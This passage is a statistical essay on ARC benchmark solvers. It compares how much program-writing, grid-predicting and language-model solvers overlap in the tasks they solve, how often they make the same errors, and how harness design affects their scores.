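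| Pair | Both solved | Overlap | Overlap by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 71 | 85% | 68% | 0.49 |
| Text and code | 77 | 92% | 73% | 0.56 |
| Image and code | 77 | 88% | 73% | 0.47 |

These groups overlap far more than DreamCoder and GPT-4 did. The overlap would be even higher if it included the 37 test inputs that Land left out, where the system had stopped early because its first candidates agreed. All three groups together solved 108, 13 more than code alone. But they also had 18 more candidates, and Land did not test whether 18 extra code candidates would have solved as many.

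Land's results for individual tasks are more convincing because each task has many attempts. On one test input, 7 of the 11 code candidates were right and all 18 other candidates were wrong. If the seven correct answers had been distributed at random among the 29 candidates, all seven would have been code only about once in 4,700 times. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though Land picked this example from 130. Nine of the code candidates were runs of the same model with the same prompt, and at least two of those runs failed, so a single run could have missed the difference between code and the other candidates.

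### Matching difficulty and retesting disagreements

Another remedy is to calculate expected agreement separately for tasks of similar difficulty and then add up the results. In the example with two halves, this predicts 130 shared tasks, which matches the number the unrelated solvers share. The probability of solving a real task isn't known, so researchers have to estimate difficulty from people's success rates or from other solvers.

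Adjusting for human success rates removes only part of the effect of difficulty, because a task that is hard for people may be easy for a program. Other solvers' results are a better guide to difficulty for machines, but if those solvers all work like the two being compared, adjusting for their results could remove the similarity the researcher is looking for.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also checked whether question difficulty explained this trend, and concluded that it was not a major cause because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. That conclusion may not hold for a set of ARC tasks, which may well vary more in difficulty.

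Another method considers only the tasks that one solver solved and the other didn't. DreamCoder alone solved 44 tasks and GPT-4 alone solved 59. If each of these 103 tasks were equally likely to favour either solver, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. GPT-4's higher score is therefore only weak evidence that it was the better solver overall.

Running both solvers again on the tasks where they disagreed can show whether the disagreements reflect different abilities. For the two unrelated solvers above, the expected number of tasks that only the first solved is 50. On a second run, each solver should solve about 27 of those, so the first solver's apparent advantage disappears. For the solvers with opposite strengths, the expected number is 148, of which the first should solve about 116 on a second run and the second about 18. This test takes fairly little compute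 because it skips every task on which the solvers agreed.

### Comparing wrong answers

Kappa treats any two failures as agreement. Goel and colleagues object that this makes two models that are always wrong in different ways look perfectly consistent. Their measure, CAPA, counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option when these are available.

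Two solvers' shared mistakes can reveal connections that their shared successes can't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. With three wrong options, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, but pairs of the 71 models in one dataset matched about 60% of the time on average. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, matched 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

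ARC should suit this comparison even better, because a grid can be wrong in so many ways that two random errors would almost never match. But solvers' errors aren't random. On one of Land's test inputs, 12 of the 29 candidates gave the same wrong grid, another 8 agreed on a different wrong grid, and only one was right. No group had more than 11 candidates, so the 12 must have come from at least two of the three groups. Evidently, solvers that receive the task in quite different forms can still produce the same wrong answer.

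Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with this by setting the chance level from other models. For each question, they estimate how often two wrong answers from the remaining models match, so a popular mistake counts for less. They also separate two quantities:

- Joint failure is how often both models fail when at least one of them does.
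- Error agreement is how often their answers match when both fail.

Multiplying these gives the probability of a shared wrong answer when at least one model is wrong. Tieman and Markou ran each of their 38 models five times per question and compared two models by pairing every run of one with every run of the other, which limits the influence of a single unlucky run.

For DreamCoder and GPT-4, joint failure is 271/374, or 72%. Error agreement is nearly impossible to calculate because DreamCoder answers only when it finds a program that fits all the demonstrations. It found one for 75 of the 400 tasks, and 70 of those programs gave the right test output. DreamCoder therefore gave only five wrong answers, so it had no answer to compare with GPT-4's on at least 266 of the 271 shared failures.

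### Same tasks, different methods

Two solvers could solve exactly the same tasks in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two ways to sort a list. Quicksort picks an item and separates the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then sorts each group the same way. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both always produce the same result, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart. In ARC, a solver with a false-positive rule normally gives the wrong answer, but two different rules can give the same answer on the test input, as the most-common-colour and top-row rules did in the made-up task.

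Geirhos and colleagues also argue that two systems with zero error consistency can't be using the same strategy. This is reasonable for systems that always give the same answer to the same input, but it fails for solvers whose answers vary from run to run. If a solver had a 50% chance of solving each task, two of its runs would have an expected kappa of about 0, even though both used the same method.

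Differences in the number of attempts allowed can have a similar effect. GPT-4 solved 59 of the training tasks on its first attempt and 85 within three. Someone who compared the two sets of solved tasks without knowing their source would think a second solver had solved 26 tasks that the first missed, but the same model had simply been given two more attempts.

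## Whether direct prediction and rule-finding solve different tasks

DreamCoder and GPT-4 differed in almost every way, so the low overlap in the tasks they solved is weak evidence about how writing programs differs from writing grids. In a much more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues trained two copies of one language model on the same practice tasks, one to write programs (induction) and the other to write output grids (transduction). The two copies solved mostly different tasks.

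Earlier researchers had disagreed about which method was better. RobustFill, a 2017 study by Jacob Devlin and colleagues, found that induction worked better than transduction on a narrower range of problems. The MindsAI team, which led the ARC competition when Li and colleagues were working, favoured transduction with test-time training.

### Two copies of one model

Li and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights as the base model because its training text included source code. For the main comparison, they generated 100,000 practice tasks from 100 hand-written programs. They trained one copy of the model to write the program behind each task and another to write the output grid, giving both the same demonstration pairs and test input.

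At test time, the program writer produced 2,048 programs per task and discarded those that failed on a demonstration pair. The grid writer used beam search, which extends the 20 most probable partial grids in parallel and returns the most probable complete ones. Each copy had two tries.

The copies therefore had the same architecture, starting weights and practice tasks, but only the one that wrote programs could check thousands of candidates.

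Li and colleagues also combined the two copies with a simple rule:

1. If at least one program fits all the demonstration pairs, answer with the output of a fitting program.
2. If none does, answer with the predicted grid.

The combined solver tries programs first because it can detect when they have failed. But a false-positive rule can prevent the solver from submitting a correct grid. In the made-up task about the most common colour, suppose the corner rule is the only program that fits. The solver then submits a grid of 8s, even if the grid writer would have predicted 3s.

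### How many tasks they shared

The test was the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The program writer solved 11.07% of them (about 44 tasks), the grid writer 13.50% (54 tasks) and the combination 19.50% (78 tasks). The paper's Venn diagram draws one mark per task without printing totals, but these scores limit what the totals can be:

| | Tasks, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Only the program writer solved | at least 24 |
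| Only the grid writer solved | at least 34 |
| Both solved | at most 20 |

The middle number is 44 + 54 − 78 = 20. It is an upper limit because the combination can lose tasks that one of its members solves. In that case, the true union is larger than 78 and the true overlap is smaller than 20. If the solvers' successes were independent, both would solve about 6 of the same tasks.

Two neural networks can also solve different tasks by chance, since training starts from random numbers. To test this, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starts and measured how strongly the sets of solved tasks correlated. The sets correlated strongly among program writers and among grid writers, but not between the two kinds. If the kind of model made no difference, a pattern this strong would appear fewer than four times in a thousand.

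The near-zero correlation is the best evidence in the literature that the two methods have different strengths. Some ARC tasks are easier for almost any solver, which alone should make the two sets of solved tasks correlate positively. A correlation near zero suggests that tasks that suited one method tended not to suit the other, offsetting this effect.

The retraining experiment rules out luck, but it can't show which part of the method is responsible. Every program writer had 2,048 tries and a check, both of which the grid writers lacked. Program writers might therefore resemble one another because they all look for explicit rules, or because they all search and check.

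### Counting and judging shape

Li and colleagues tested later versions of the two solvers, trained on more practice tasks, to see what kind of task suited each method. They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks grouped by the single concept each one illustrates. The program writer did best on concepts such as counting. The grid writer did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, or whether something is nearer the top or bottom.

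A likely reason is that Python has an exact command for counting and none for "more horizontal". A programmer has to choose a definition, such as whether the smallest box around the shape is wider than it is tall. This definition fails when a tall shape has one thin arm sticking out sideways. A neural network can weigh several features of the shape together instead. But it has no dedicated mechanism for counting, and on a large grid being off by one usually means a wrong answer.

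The grid writer also did better on ConceptARC overall. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because ConceptARC tasks use one concept at a time, whereas many ARC tasks combine several. Concepts are easy to combine in code. If a program can already find the largest object and reflect an object, it needs only one more line to reflect the largest object. The grid writer has to do all the steps at once and cannot store an intermediate result.

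These explanations fit the results, but Li and colleagues proposed them after seeing which concepts favoured which method. The training tasks also contain little that is really fuzzy, because a Python program generated every grid, so even "more horizontal" had an exact definition. The direct-prediction model learned from these exact rules and was still better at the perceptual concepts, perhaps because an approximate version of a rule is often enough to produce the right grid.

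### With more training and more search

Li and colleagues then improved both solvers in several steps. They generated more and better practice tasks, raised the number of programs per task to 10,000 and then 20,000, and gave the grid writer test-time training. The last row adds reranking of candidates across augmentations, which comes from a later version of the paper. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the others, and all figures are percentages of the 400 tasks.

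| Version | Programs | Grids | Combined | Shared, at most | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 practice tasks, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07 | 13.50 | 19.50 | 5.07 | 1.49 |
| 100,000 practice tasks, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78 | 15.25 | 26.50 | 7.53 | 2.86 |
| 200,000 practice tasks | 30.50 | 19.25 | 37.50 | 12.25 | 5.87 |
| The same, with test-time training | 30.50 | 29.75 | 43.25 | 17.00 | 9.07 |
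| 400,000 practice tasks, test-time training and reranking | 38.00 | 43.00 | 56.75 | 24.25 | 16.34 |

In the final version, the two methods solved at most 97 of the same tasks, or 24.25% of the total (38.00 + 43.00 − 56.75). If their successes were independent, the expected overlap would be 65 tasks, or 16.3% (0.38 × 0.43).

The true number of tasks that both solvers solved is probably not far below 97. About 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the wrong test output. If the same share of tasks had a wrong program that fitted, there would be about 15 such tasks. The combination could have lost a correct grid on each, so the solvers would have shared at least 82. This estimate is rough because the 9% comes from an earlier version and counts programs rather than tasks. Still, the final solvers most likely agreed more than chance would predict, with a kappa between about 0.17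 and 0.33. Kappa was 0.18 for DreamCoder and GPT-4.

As the solvers improved, the maximum possible overlap between them rose from 46% to 64% of the tasks the weaker one solved. Stronger solvers share more tasks by chance, so this rise doesn't show that they became more alike. The highest possible kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed between 0.33 and 0.38 in every row.

In the version with 200,000 practice tasks, test-time training added 42 tasks to the grid writer's total but only 23 to the combination's. So programs already solved nearly half of the tasks the grid writer gained.

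The later rows are also less well controlled than the first. The largest collection includes 100,000 examples that only the grid writer could use, because they lacked suitable programs, and only the grid writer trained at test time. A difference between the final solvers could therefore come from their training rather than their method. The main evidence that the method matters is the first row and the retrained copies.

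### A few hundred programs instead of 20,000

Induction contributed far less when Li and colleagues had to generate fewer programs. ARC-AGI-1's private test limits computing time, so they ran a version that wrote only a few hundred programs per task (336 according to the text, 384 according to a table). Induction scored 4%, transduction 18% and the combination 19%.

On the 100 tasks, adding the programs raised the score by one task. The programs solved four tasks, up to three of which the grid writer had also solved. Four tasks are too few to say much about overlap, but the result shows that a "complementary" solver can add very little when it is weak.

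The smaller search explains part of the drop from 38% to 4%. The budget was 50 to 60 times lower, and Greenblatt's system gained roughly ten points for every tenfold increase in samples. At that rate, a cut of this size would lower the score by 17 or 18 points, to about 20%. The rest of the drop presumably came from the private tasks being harder and from other savings. Transduction's score also fell, from 43% to 18%, but by a smaller proportion.

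### Other solvers in combination

Akyürek and colleagues' test-time-trained transductive solver reached 47.1% on the public evaluation set, and 61.9% when they added the models from Li and colleagues. The gain may come from programs solving tasks that grid prediction misses. But Li's models also include one that predicts grids directly, trained on a larger and different set of practice tasks, so some of the gain could come from better direct prediction.

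A large gain from combining solvers doesn't necessarily mean that they work in different ways. Pooling the entries to the 2020 competition raised the score by 29 points, from 20% to 49%, although most of the successes came from brute-force program search. The final combination of Li and colleagues gained less than 14 points over its better member, though it had only two members and had to choose between their answers.

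*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program-search system with no neural network. AlexNot starts from hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It then uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples well, balancing each program's errors against its complexity. It returns a range of answers with estimated probabilities.

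AlexNot, a pure search program, scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. That score is surprisingly good for a set designed to resist brute-force search. The winner of the 2020 competition, also a pure search program, scored only 1.6% on the semi-private set. However, AlexNot's score may be inflated, because anyone designing pattern detectors by hand can look at the public tasks.

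AlexNot uses so little compute that Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC, the transductive winner of the 2025 competition, within the competition's time limit. Together, the two solvers scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. ARC Prize lists NVARC alone at about 24%, a difference of about 7.5 points, or about nine tasks out of 120.

Those two scores may come from different sets, though, since NVARC's is for the private tasks and the leaderboard score may be for the semi-private ones. If the sets differ, the gap has a standard error of nearly six points, so some or all of it could be chance. If we take the gap at face value and assume that AlexNot does as well on hidden tasks as on public ones, AlexNot solved about 16 tasks, nine that NVARC missed and seven that NVARC also solved. If their successes were independent, they would share about four. Combining the two would then give a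 real gain, even though they agree more than independent solvers would, much as in Li's final version.

Combining AlexNot with NVARC is a good argument for adding a cheap second solver of a different kind. But the two differ in training data, design and cost as well as in method, so the combination can't show that AlexNot was useful because it wrote rules.

### Why the solved sets differ

In theory, Li and colleagues point out, the two methods should not be so complementary. With unlimited practice and a sufficiently flexible network, both should converge on the same predictions. To see why, imagine that the program writer has learned the true probability of every program f, given the demonstration pairs D and the test input x, and that the grid writer has learned the true probability of every output grid y. Since each grid comes from running some program, the two are linked:

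P(y | D, x) = the sum of P(f | D, x) over all programs f for which f(x) = y

In the made-up task, suppose the most-common-colour rule has a probability of 0.5, the corner rule 0.3 and the top-row rule 0.2. The most-common-colour and top-row rules both give a grid of 3s, so an ideal grid writer would give that grid a probability of 0.7 and the grid of 8s 0.3. Both solvers would choose the grid of 3s. An ideal program writer's programs wouldn't need checking, because it would never propose one that fails on a demonstration.

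Real networks fall far short of this ideal, and in different ways. One difference comes from search. If a network that writes programs gives the correct program a probability of only 1 in 200, it will almost certainly find it within 2,048 tries, and checking the programs against the demonstrations will remove most of the wrong ones. A network that predicts the grid directly and gives the correct grid the same probability will normally submit a different one. Induction can therefore solve tasks where the model's first program is nearly always wrong, as long as the model occasionally writes the right one and the demonstrations rule out the others.

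That explains the tasks that only programs solve, but not the tasks that only the grid writer solves. Even with 20,000 programs per task, adding the grid writer raised the score from 38.00% to 56.75%, a gain of 75 tasks. For many of these, the correct program was probably so long or unusual that the model almost never wrote it.

What a solver finds by searching also depends on what it learns during the search. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025), the solver alternated between writing programs and training on them, with failed programs relabelled as solutions to other tasks. This did better than search alone with the same number of predictions per task. But the system solved none of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, so neither making more predictions nor using them better helps if the model can't generate correct programs.

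Which method solved more tasks depended heavily on the training data. When GPT-4 wrote the task descriptions instead of GPT-4o-mini, the program writer gained 31 tasks and the grid writer only 7, which put the program writer ahead. Either experiment alone could therefore have been misleading about which method is better in general. But both copies were trained on the same data each time, so the data alone can't explain why they solved different tasks.

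Direct prediction also does not need hundreds of thousands of practice tasks generated from programs. The small network by mvakde, trained from scratch on the public ARC puzzles, scored 44% on the same evaluation set, close to Li's 43.00% with a pretrained language model and 400,000 practice tasks.

The value of checking is clearest outside the few-shot format. ARC-AGI-3 places a solver in a small game without telling it the rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a model writes the game's rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what has happened so far, and uses the result to plan its moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's standard test. Checking can't explain the whole gain, because the harness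 also helps with planning, and it reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

A wrong rule is also easier to detect in a game, because every move produces new evidence. The demonstration pairs in an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task are fixed, so the benefit should be smaller there.

The results suggest that which kind of solver succeeds depends on both the task and the tools. Some rules are short and exact in Python, while others are hard to express in it but easy for a network to approximate. This explains why retrained copies of each kind of solver kept succeeding on the same tasks, and why programs did better on counting and direct prediction did better on shape. The search budget, the check and the training data then determine how many of the tasks within its reach a solver actually solves. A task is not inductive or transductive in itself, because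 programs might solve the shape tasks too if their language had a good built-in test for "more horizontal".

### What is left of the divide

Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that improving program search or training direct-prediction models on more data was unlikely to be fruitful. They called for solvers that combine direct prediction with rule-finding, for example by writing programs whose basic operations are neural networks.

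The first half of that forecast has held up poorly. NVARC won in 2025 with a mainly transductive solver and a large collection of synthetic puzzles. However, its win makes the distinction between direct prediction and rule-finding less clear, because the team had done the complex reasoning in advance. According to NVIDIA, the final models only had to recognise and adapt patterns.

The English instructions in Berman's system are close to a program whose operations are carried out by a neural network. "Recolour the shapes that are wider than they are tall" states an explicit rule, and a language model decides what counts as a shape and which ones are wide. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. Berman's earlier system, which wrote Python, scored 53.6%, but it also used an older model, so the gain doesn't measure how much switching to English helped.

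Later systems, such as Frieder's and Nguyen and Trinh's, use both programs and directly written grids on the same task, so it is hard to say which tasks they solve by induction.

Land's results suggest that writing code no longer sets a solver apart very much. Measured by kappa, the code candidates differed from the text and image candidates about as much as those two groups differed from each other, though neither of them wrote programs. All three kappas are also above the highest value possible for Li's solvers, but the figures are hard to compare directly because Land's groups made many attempts at each task. One plausible reason for the closer agreement is that newer models may work out a rule in text even when they answer with a grid.

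Choosing between the answers has become a larger part of the problem. Under Li's rule, any program that fits the demonstrations takes priority over the predicted grid. Land instead gives a judge model all the candidates and their reasoning in one long prompt. On the made-up task, a judge could compare the corner rule with the most-common-colour rule and prefer the second because it seems more natural, even though both fit the demonstrations. The judge could also choose wrongly, because Land notes that a model can confidently give a wrong answer with fluent, coherent reasoning.

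Executable rules still have an advantage because anyone can run them on a new input to see what they do, but they can add little to the best scores. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 without running code, so a solver that writes programs could add at most about five of the 120 tasks.

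## Whether different language models solve different tasks

ARC Prize's results page for November 2026 lists ten entries with the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. Four come from Google, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. These models must solve largely the same tasks, because each fails so few.

Each of the ten entries lost 1.5 of the 100 credits. Any two lost at most 3 between them, so they share at least 97. All ten lost at most 15, so they share at least 85. High accuracy alone guarantees this much overlap, so only the lost credits can show whether the models fail alike.

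### The missing credit and a half

The decimals in the scores suggest that the models lose some points in the same place. A score normally ends in .5 when a model gets one of two test inputs right on an odd number of tasks. Between June and November 2026, 19 entries scored 94.5% or more, all ending in .5. Only seven of the 18 lower scores from the same months do. If each model half-solved tasks by separate chance, no more than about half of the top scores should end in .5. The 19 entries aren't independent, since one company's models probably resemble each other, but they come from six companies, and six coin tosses all land heads only once in 64 times. The most likely explanation is a single task with two test inputs, one of which nearly every strong model gets wrong.

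The other full credit is harder to interpret. Suppose each of the ten models failed one more task on average, at random. More than a third of such models would fail no other task and score 99.5%, but no entry has that score. The chance that none of the ten would reach it is about 1% if the models are independent, and about 25% if each company counts as a single draw, so the case for a second shared failure is weak.

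A shared failure could have several causes, and the models' wrong answers would help to tell them apart:

| Explanation | The models' wrong answers | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the recorded answer | Nearly all the same grid | Most draw that grid too |
| Ambiguous demonstrations | A few grids, each from a reasonable rule | Divided among the same grids |
| Shared weakness | Either alike or varied | Mostly right |
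| Coincidence | On different tasks | No pattern |

Land found an example of the second kind among ARC-AGI-2's public tasks. A legend in the grid matches symbols to colours, and the test input can be read with the legend either unchanged or inverted. Every model applied the legend unchanged, but the recorded answer requires inverting it. Better reasoning might not help with such a task, because the input allows both readings.

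ARC-AGI-1's private set seems free of outright mistakes. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the two people who tested it matched the recorded answers to all 100 tasks between them. However, the ten models took the semi-private test, a different set that ARC Prize selected by hand.

Outsiders can't check which semi-private tasks a model missed. Land could not inspect even his own solver's logs. ARC Prize could settle much of the question by numbering the test inputs and publishing which ones each model got right, without revealing the tasks.

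Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* collects the attempts that ARC Prize has released on the public evaluation sets of both editions. It covers 526 items and 80 test-takers, which gives up to 3,160 pairs of test-takers to compare. The database marks the benchmark as saturated, so comparing older models with each other would be more informative than comparing the newest ones.

### Weak models in 2025

When ARC-AGI-2 was new, models solved too few of its tasks to be compared. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed scores for reasoning models from several companies. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o3 scored 60.8%, Claude Opus 4 35.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.0% and DeepSeek R1 21.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, no model scored above 8.6%. ARC Prize inferred from the low scores across all the models that the systems "share common limitations".

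That is a fair inference about the failures, since all the models lacked something that most of the tasks required, but not about the successes. Opus 4's 8.6% is about ten tasks and o3's 6.5% is about eight, and these could be the same tasks or entirely different ones. Opus 4 was ahead of o3 on ARC-AGI-2 despite being far behind it on ARC-AGI-1, which might indicate different strengths, but a lead of two or three tasks could easily be luck.

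### A different model or another try

The most useful period for comparing models is late 2025, when the best ones solved between about a third and just over half of ARC-AGI-2. Land's solver, which combined models from three companies, scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per task. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72. But most of Land's 29 candidate answers per test input came from one model:

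| Model | Text | Image | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 also judged the candidates. The solver relied mostly on GPT-5.2 but scored 20 points higher than the 52.9% that GPT-5.2 scored by itself. Some of that gain came from other companies' models and some from giving GPT-5.2 many more tries.

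The two can be separated in principle. Let a be the probability that model A solves a certain task in one run, and b the probability for model B. After one run of A, a second run of A adds a(1 − a) of a task on average, while a run of B adds b(1 − a). Here is a made-up set of 100 tasks on which both models average 80%:

| Tasks | A's chance on each | B's chance on each | Second run of A adds | Run of B adds |
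|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | ½ | ½ | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **100** | | | **5** | **15** |

Model B solves 15 tasks that model A missed, but running A again would have added five, so only ten of the 15 are due to B being a different model.

Land didn't run this comparison. A full run costs about $2,400, and he lists removing one model at a time among the experiments he couldn't afford. He also says he doesn't know whether the one Opus candidate was worth more than an extra candidate from GPT-5.2 or Gemini. During development, Opus seemed to be the only solver of several tasks when it reasoned in text. But in the final public run, 130 test inputs had all 29 candidates, and text candidates from any model were the only correct ones on two of them, so Opus can't have been the sole solver on more than two. When Opus wrote code or read images,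 it mostly solved tasks that the other models also solved, and Land dropped those candidates. Gemini and GPT-5.2 complemented each other better on images. Land has published the full record of the public run, so anyone could compare pairs of GPT-5.2's image candidates with pairs that include one from Gemini.

A solver evidently doesn't need models from more than one company to score about 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Poetiq's earlier system mixed Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and some open models. In December 2025, Poetiq switched to GPT-5.2 alone and reached 75% for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The system has the model write code, runs it, fixes errors and combines several independent runs. Land's solver, which uses models from three companies, scored 76.1% on the same tasks at $19.69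 each, a lead of little more than one task. Adding Gemini might still have improved Poetiq's system.

The AI company Imbue (2026) got a similar result with a stronger model. Its evolutionary search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the public set from 88.1% to 95.1%, at $8.71 per task. The credits Gemini lost fell from about 14 to about 6, so more search recovered over half of what it had missed. If another company's model had solved the tasks Gemini solved only with this search, the two models would have looked complementary, even though Gemini could solve those tasks too.

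### Models that make the same mistakes

Research on multiple-choice tests also suggests that combining models from different companies may help less than hoped. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, in the larger of their two datasets. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected from random guessing. Every pair of models agreed more often than chance. In the smaller dataset, which covered 71 models, the agreement was 60%.

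Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what makes two models' errors match. The last row below adds up their coefficients for accuracy:

| Feature of the pair | Added agreement, 349 models | Added agreement, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

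Among the 71 models, the overlap between two models' mistakes depended far more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Two strong models from different companies would be expected to share more mistakes than two average models from the same company. Among the 349 models, a shared company or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own band from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not affect the result. Similarity, measured by CAPA, still rose with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests.

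Neither study shows that strong models reason alike. Exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting, so even unrelated test-takers will often pick the same one. CAPA doesn't correct for this, because its chance level is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the trend. On a question with a mistaken key, good models would all choose the correct option and be marked wrong. As models improve, they stop missing the sound questions, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of their "errors". The half credit that ARC's top models keep losing could have the same cause.

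The percentages don't transfer to ARC, because two random wrong grids would almost never match. So two solvers that produce the same wrong grid very probably have something in common. It might be a false-positive rule that comes naturally to any solver, or just a habit such as returning the input unchanged. The causes of agreement may also differ. Exam questions test facts, and models trained on much the same text may learn the same misconceptions. ARC tasks don't require such facts, but models could still have trained on the same puzzles or have the same difficulty with grids written as text.

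The broader finding, that better models fail on more of the same items than chance predicts, could well hold for ARC, but someone would have to measure it. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to grade, but ARC grids are easy to grade. Land's published results aren't enough to settle the question. For example, the 12 candidates that agreed on a wrong grid for one test input could all have come from GPT-5.2.

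Shared mistakes also matter when one model judges another's answers. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. GPT-5.2 could have had this problem when judging Land's candidate answers, because it had written most of them. But when Land tried a mixed panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Opus, it chose less accurately than three GPT-5.2 judges did, perhaps because Gemini and Opus were weaker judges.

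### The harness is part of the solver

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software around it, although all these comparisons treat the model's ability as fixed. The clearest evidence comes from the games of ARC-AGI-3, where the score depends on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, from a run that used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

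ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning improved scores a lot in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none".

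The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The same model reached 95.35% with the rule-writing harness of Zeng and colleagues.

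According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But identical software can still favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. A harness adapted to a company's models avoids this, but the score then reflects the company's engineering as well as the model.

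In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 the whole task fits in one prompt, so a model doesn't have to keep track of earlier moves. Its score still depends on how the grid is written and what software is used with the model. Land tried nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that poor ones lowered performance by about 10% compared with comma-separated values. Symbolica's coding agent raised Claude Opus 4.5's score about ten points more than it raised GPT-5.2's, so the gap between the two depends on the agent as well as the models.

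A shared harness can also make different models look more alike. Land found that when he prescribed a sequence of reasoning steps, his candidates tended to converge on the same answer, which was often wrong on hard tasks. ARC Prize gives every commercial model its tasks in much the same way, so the half credit that the top models keep losing might be due to the presentation rather than to the task or the models. An easy way to test this would be to show the models the same test input as an image, or let them run code on it.

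## How solvers fail, and whether people fail on the same tasks

Two solvers can fail the same task for unrelated reasons. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, sort the failures of program-writing solvers into three classes: the solver could not express the rule, ran out of time before finding it, or accepted a wrong one. They use the classes to decide how to improve a solver, but the class of a failure also helps predict whether other solvers will fail the same task.

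DreamCoder, a program-search system, can't express a rule that copies a pattern from a demonstration output into the test output, because its programs work on one grid at a time. Running it again or for longer doesn't help. Any solver whose programs have the same limit should fail these tasks too. A language model has the whole task in its prompt, so it might be able to solve them.

A solver that wrote random Python would have the opposite problem. It could express every ARC rule but would almost never find a correct program in the time available. These failures should change from run to run and become rarer with more time. Two solvers may still fail on many of the same tasks, since a rule that needs a long program in one language often needs a long one in another. Reasoning models also run out of time. Nguyen and Trinh forced their model to answer once its reasoning reached a fixed length,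 and those answers were rarely right. But the tasks that reach the limit are probably also the hardest, so more time might not have helped.

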